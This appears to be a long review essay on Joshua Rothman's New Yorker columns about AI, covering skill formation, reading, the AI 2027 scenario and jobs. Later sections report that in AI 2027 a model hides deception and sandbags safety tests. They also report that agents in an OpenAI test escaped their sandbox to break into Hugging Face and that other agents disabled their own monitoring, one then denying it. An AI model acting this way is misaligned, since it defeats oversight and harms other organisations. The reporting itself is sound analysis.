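People have benefited from handing over mental work before. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives the example of accounting software, which moved professionals from raw calculation to finding better tax strategies. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) lists a study in which developers who got Copilot, an AI coding assistant, shifted toward core coding and away from coordination. The change persisted for about two years and is hard to see as a loss. Delegation can even improve what people do alone. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of senior patent lawyers whose unaided work improved after they had used an AI drafting assistant.

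The junior lawyers in that study didn't improve. An accountant who stopped doing sums had already learned how and could tell when a total looked wrong. A beginner who never does them can't check a total this way, and Shen and Tamkin wanted to know what happens to people at that stage. They had 52 programmers, most of them experienced, complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an assistant that could write all the code. That half scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterward and, on average, didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. Screen recordings showed the other group running into errors and fixing them unaided, and Shen and Tamkin attribute that group's better scores to this process, which matches the trying and trying again that Rothman describes.

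The same recordings complicate his argument. Programmers who just had the assistant do the work averaged 39 percent on the quiz. The highest average among the AI users, 86 percent, came from people who also had it write the code but then questioned it until they understood the code. Each average covers only a few people, because the 26 AI users were sorted into six patterns of use. Still, the highest-scoring group let the assistant write the code while doing the thinking themselves, a combination that the choice between pilot and passenger leaves out. The case for delegation is good when people already know the work or make a point of learning it, but weak for a novice who just wants to finish.

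### Reading and culture

In "What's Happening to Reading?", published in June 2025, Rothman describes a decline in reading that was well under way before chatbots. The share of American thirteen-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 27 percent to 14 percent in about a decade. The lower figure comes from the 2022–23 school year, too early for ChatGPT to have had much effect. The blogger jsr6720 quotes the statistic in *2000 words on people not reading as much* but finds the comparison unfair, because people once read partly for lack of anything else to do.

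In Rothman's account, AI adds a second kind of reader. He discusses the economist Tyler Cowen, whose doubts about the rationalists Rothman had shared in 2021. Cowen had announced that he was "writing for the AIs", in the hope that future readers could consult a model of how he thought. He had started posting about unremarkable periods of his childhood so that an AI could someday write a good biography of him. Cowen quoted the passage with approval in the Marginal Revolution post *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025), and hoped that the AIs could get past the magazine's paywall.

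Rothman predicts that over the next decade or so readers may start with a summary or an altered version of a text and decide only later whether to look for the original, much as they now download a sample of a book. As a writer he may not like it, but he expects readers and their AIs to "collapse the space between reading and editing". But in a passage quoted in Cultural Snow's *About (the end of?) reading* (2025), he writes that AI "reads, but is not a reader", because its interests depend on what somebody asks it. It is therefore useful for reading only as long as there are people who have read enough to ask good questions. Shen and Tamkin have the same worry about programmers who can't check the code. The blogger behind Cultural Snow adds that AI is helping to destroy the reading culture it depends on. That could happen, although a summary can also lead somebody to a book they wouldn't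 otherwise have opened.

Rothman published "A.I. Is Coming for Culture" later in 2025. Algorithms already steer much of what people watch and hear, and he asks what is left for the human imagination when machines can make culture too. He reports using Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, every day. This is consistent with the essay on effort, which warned people to be careful but didn't tell them to abstain. But his experience can't show whether he is being careful enough, because people are unreliable judges of what AI does for them. In a trial listed in the software engineering review, experienced developers were about 19 percent slower with AI tools from early 2025 but believed they were faster. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic puzzle experiment in which people's scores with AI overstated how well they would do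 without it. Contractor and Reyes offer some reassurance, since their AI group guessed the effect on its own test scores fairly accurately.

### The "AI-and-I" essay

*Large Language Muddle* (2025), an editorial in the literary magazine n+1 that Truthdig later republished, calls this kind of writing the AI-and-I essay. It counts more than a dozen examples in The New Yorker between April and July 2025. It calls Rothman the magazine's "prolific pop-psych writer" and names three of his essays, including the ones on effort and reading.

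The editors describe a writer who starts out dismayed, collects some figures about cheating students, tries a chatbot and comes away impressed. Rothman had asked ChatGPT to predict the course of a norovirus outbreak in his household, which it did with "verve". The writer then looks for something the machine can't match and settles on human imperfection. The editors cite as evidence Rothman's remark that human reading "involves finitude", and ask, "Are our worst qualities the best we can do?"

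That question is fair to some of the writers they quote, but not to Rothman. Because nobody can read everything, choosing a book shows something about what you care about, so finitude isn't a defect in the way forgetfulness is. In the essay on effort, he defends getting better at things, which is one of our better qualities.

The editors also criticize the genre for its resignation, which they say helps the AI industry sell its products as inevitable. This criticism fits Rothman's essay on reading, in which he writes that the power to alter his text "won't be mine to control". Longreads recommended the same essay, calling it easy to read as an admission of defeat but more rewarding as a call to arms. The editors want magazines to refuse AI-written work, and even essays about the temptation to produce it. They want professors to return to handwritten exams and one-on-one teaching, and they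 think people should feel bad for using AI.

The editors' case rests partly on a forecast that AI's progress, which they thought was already slowing, would stall. Instead, models have kept improving quickly through 2026. Shame also seems a poor response to a student who asks a chatbot to explain gene editing and remembers more of it a week later. But the editors are right that Rothman leaves too much to the individual, who is supposed to notice that a machine is doing her thinking and remind herself to do it. Schools, publishers and software companies can change the conditions under which she decides. In the mathematics trial, the students who practiced with hints didn't need to remind themselves to think, because their tutor didn't give them the solutions.

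## Columns on how seriously to take AI, 2025 and 2026

The essays on effort and reading are about what people should do with the AI they already have. In two columns from the spring of 2025, Rothman asked what AI might become and whether anyone outside the industry would influence that.

### Bungalows and light bulbs

Rothman begins *Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?*, from April 2025, with his in-laws' beach bungalow. The condo development it belongs to has hardly changed in fifty years, because its bylaws require eighty percent of the owners to agree to a sale. Then a developer made an offer. Rothman described the situation to ChatGPT. After a few minutes of research, ChatGPT's answer was that the offer was too low and that a small group of holdouts could push it up. The answer overestimated the size of the property, but ChatGPT corrected it when he pointed out the error. He thought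 a real-estate lawyer might have done better but would have taken longer than three minutes.

The story is decent evidence that AI could do useful professional work by early 2025. It would be stronger if Rothman were a real-estate lawyer, since a layman can spot a wrong measurement more easily than a wrong reading of the market.

He contrasts this experience with the habit of dismissing AI. When Thomas Edison demonstrated his light bulb in 1879, some experts declared it a failure. Rothman grants that companies exaggerate, but he argues that people who dismiss everything the companies say end up as misinformed as people who believe all of it. In the terms of his essay on rationality, people who respond the same way to every announcement have stopped updating their beliefs.

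The history of the light bulb supports both sides, though. Edison told reporters in 1878 that he had solved the problem of electric light when he hadn't. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric power. Someone in 1879 could have overestimated what electricity would do in five years and underestimated what it would do in fifty. People also remember doubters who were wrong more than those who rightly doubted inventions that failed.

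That month David Remnick asked Rothman on the radio why he was so calm about AI. "I'm pretty freaked out about it," he answered, in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*. He worried about robot armies, and about computers that set prison sentences or decide who qualifies for Medicaid. He described two possible futures. In one, AI learns to improve itself and people get little chance to intervene. In the other, the technology takes a while, and the public has time to set limits, such as a law against computers that pretend to be adults and prey on children.

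Rothman wanted people to learn from their experience with smartphones. He thought they should speak up about AI, and said that so far "we haven't tried". Remnick answered that people feel powerless against technologies this complex. Rothman agreed, but he didn't think they were totally powerless. His school district was discussing a ban on cell phones, which he found absurdly late but encouraging. However, the comparison with phones helps only in the slower future. Parents could start to restrict phones after more than a decade because phones had never taken away their ability to do so.

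### "Two Paths for A.I."

In May 2025 Rothman interviewed people who expect each of these futures. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, convinced that the company wasn't ready for what it was building. He and four others, including the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, then wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain.

The scenario depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. With its early research assistant, OpenBrain makes a week and a half's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A later model raises the pace to three times what it would be without AI. Its successor raises it only to four times, even though the company runs enough copies to equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed,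 because experiments still need computing time and somebody has to choose the right ones. By September 2027 OpenBrain has a system that is better at research than any human, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

These speeds apply only to algorithms, which Kokotajlo's team credit with about half of AI's progress. The other half comes from more computing power. If that half continues at its old pace, a 50 percent speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress only 25 percent faster:

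0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25

The scenario also shows why people can't supervise the AI adequately. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its best system, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. Together they do about 15 million person-weeks of thinking every week, much of it in a form that people can't read. If the company had a thousand supervisors, each would have to check about 15,000 person-weeks of thinking every week.

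Rothman emphasizes that the company chooses to go ahead with systems it can't properly inspect. In the original, the choice is worse because the researchers have some evidence against their system. Their probes pick up signs of deception, and the system does better on some safety tasks when they add noise to its workings, as if it had been holding back. But the evidence isn't conclusive, a Chinese rival is close behind, and a committee votes to continue. In this version, AI kills nearly everybody in 2030.

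*AI 2027* has an alternative ending, in which the committee votes to slow down. The company builds systems whose reasoning people can follow, and humanity survives, although a handful of people gain enormous power. Rothman's summary, that AI either dominates or exterminates the human race by 2030, doesn't really fit this ending. The scenario's date of 2027 was early even for Kokotajlo, whose median estimate when it came out was 2028.

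Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, take the other side in *AI as Normal Technology*, published that same April. They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread over decades and that people can control it by familiar methods. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish a system's capability from its power, or ability to change its surroundings. A highly capable system with no money, credentials or access to other computers can't change much, and people decide whether to give it those things. They also distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt those products. For example, GPT-4's success on the bar exam had little effect on legal work because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Kapoor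 and Narayanan cite an August 2024 survey that found 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, though it took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Their main precedent is electricity, whose effect on productivity became clear about forty years after Edison's first power station.

They look to industry for safety measures such as fail-safes, circuit breakers, audits, and the rule that a machine or program should get only the access it needs. They expect more and more people to have jobs controlling AI.

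Rothman's account matches the original on these points, including its exclusion of military AI. Kapoor and Narayanan left it out because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis. The exclusion is reasonable for a paper but leaves a large gap in the forecast. AI spreads slowly when customers, courts and regulators can say no, and a government that fears losing a war may override them. Fear of China is also why OpenBrain's committee continues. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* counts this among the frightening scenarios already under way.

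### Why the experts disagree

Rothman attributes the gap between the two reports partly to worldview. People in Silicon Valley expect rapid transformation, while East Coast academics recoil from it. People in the industry want to make history, and many outside it are tired of hype. This plausibly explains who believes what, but, as with Hinton, knowing what type of person an idea suits doesn't show whether the idea is right.

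His point about the shape of stories is more useful. *AI 2027* reads like science fiction, and events in a good story build toward a climax. Each added detail makes the scenario more vivid but less probable. If a story has ten steps and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before, the whole story has only about a 35 percent chance of coming true. Kokotajlo responds that many of the details are interchangeable. He told Rothman that an intelligence explosion and a struggle to control it are more likely than not, and could come about in many ways. That defense works for details such as where China builds its data centers, but not for the claim that AI research will keep speeding up, because every route requires that.

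Rothman also worried that politicians could do as they liked while experts argued. The House had just passed a budget bill with a clause to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. The experts were no closer to agreement by then, but governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had objected, so senators evidently didn't need experts to agree on a forecast before acting. By March 2026 the White House was again seeking to override state AI laws.

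Rothman himself proposes thinking of AI as a factory that produces thought. Factories contain dangerous machines, and a well-run one has safety rules and workers who answer for what it makes. He wants the people in this "cognitive factory" to stay accountable too, whichever forecast is right. As in his essay on effort, he hopes people will choose to be the pilot instead of the passenger.

The factory analogy mostly reflects Kapoor and Narayanan's view, and it takes their conclusion for granted. Workers can answer for a machine if they can see what it is doing and shut it down. Kokotajlo doubts they will be able to do either. If the machines redesigned themselves every week and might hide their faults, holding the workers accountable would only settle whom to blame afterward. The proposal is still good advice until then, since a company that keeps its systems readable and limits their access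 is less likely to reach that point. But the company would have to give up speed, which is the choice OpenBrain's committee faced.

The bungalow owners were better protected, because 80 percent of them had to agree before anyone could tear the place down, whereas any AI company with enough money can go ahead without anyone else's consent.

### Self-improvement since 2025

In the May column Rothman called recursive self-improvement largely hypothetical because AI systems were only assisting human researchers, a description that is now out of date. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Engineers were contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September post on the pace of AI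 development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that about 88 percent of code changes there still needed a person to steer or contribute.

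The two companies' figures are compatible. Suppose programming takes 40 percent of a research team's time and AI makes it instantaneous. The other 60 percent takes as long as before, so the team gets at most about 1.7 times as much done (1 / 0.6). To speed up further, AI also has to take over choosing and interpreting experiments. Anthropic's 26 percent figure suggests that this has begun. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, also said in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the lab's October report. Still, the scenario had OpenBrain working 50 percent faster on algorithms by early 2026, and a leading lab that saw no significant speed-up months later was behind that schedule.

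The two camps have moved closer. In November 2025 they published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody builds a system that can do roughly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it came soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for companies secretly attempting an intelligence explosion. Rothman had wanted experts to give politicians something to work with, and the essay was a good start. By then Kokotajlo had pushed his own estimate back to around 2030.

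Narayanan still defends his framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July talk to machine-learning researchers, he said it holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go a little further and call AI transformative. They expect it to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will determine the pace of its effects. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

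The disagreement is therefore narrower than when Rothman wrote, and is mostly about whether AI can do the open-ended part of research well enough to remove the bottleneck. A few companies could find out before the rest of the economy shows any sign of it, so slow adoption elsewhere is less reassuring than it seems.

### Agents outside their limits

Rothman returned to these subjects in 2026. WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* lists two more of his columns, "Can A.I. 'Go Rogue'?" and "Will A.I. Still Take Our Jobs?".

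Rogue AI became a news story that summer. In *Is A.I. Above the Law?*, Lepore (2026) describes an OpenAI test of agents, which are AI models with software that lets them use tools and carry out tasks. Hundreds of the agents worked together to leave the closed test area and break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and the following week OpenAI said its test had gone wrong.

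Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, used the phrase in March, months before the public heard of the break-in. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* objects that it encourages journalists to hype the supposed humanity of machines. The objection is fair if "rogue" implies resentment or a wish to be free. But, as in Hinton's argument about control, agents that break rules and enter other people's computers are dangerous with or without such feelings. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) concedes the danger in its subtitle, "But they still pose risks."

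The incident partly supports each side of Rothman's May column. The test area was the sort of safeguard that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, and it failed. Yet people discovered the break-in, traced it and ended it, as they would after an industrial accident. A later disclosure is more troubling for the cognitive factory, because supervisors can't answer for a machine that tampers with its own monitoring, whatever the cause. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

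Many people in the industry share the worry. The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that over 1,300 executives, researchers and engineers signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The computer scientist Cal Newport, who quotes Hubinger, thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale but that chasing it can still do harm. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, thinks people should be afraid, and he also wants aggressive regulation. A lawmaker could support rules for agents without deciding between Newport and Futrelle.

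### Jobs

AI has so far changed jobs less than forecast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. That December, The New Yorker ran Newport's "Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025". Newport's June 2026 column, "Instead of Taking Your Job, A.I. Might Transform It", appeared under Open Questions and is easy to mistake for Rothman's. The small-business owners he interviewed were using AI to build simple time-saving programs, similar to those he had made in a summer job as a teenager. On his own site, Newport notes that Altman was by then "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but now said that it would replace large parts of jobs and change what people do in them.

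A few business owners don't represent a whole economy, but others have reached similar conclusions. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks without taking over the jobs they belong to. The economics writer Noah Smith says in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (Smith, 2026) that the belief that AI mainly displaces workers is an article of faith among people he knows in San Francisco.

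The best evidence on the other side is payroll data cited in Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026). Stanford economists found in the data that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16 percent in just over a year. The job market as a whole can be healthy despite such a fall. If those workers were 1 percent of the workforce, losing 16 percent of their jobs would lower total employment by 0.16 percent, which is easy to miss. AI may not be the only cause, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

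If AI is responsible, the loss affects more than the people who can't find work. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggested that programmers learn a new tool partly by running into errors and fixing them. A company that gives this work to AI and stops hiring beginners can save money for years while its experienced staff check the output. But Rothman's factory depends on workers who understand the machines well enough to take responsibility for them, and those workers need entry-level jobs to learn in.
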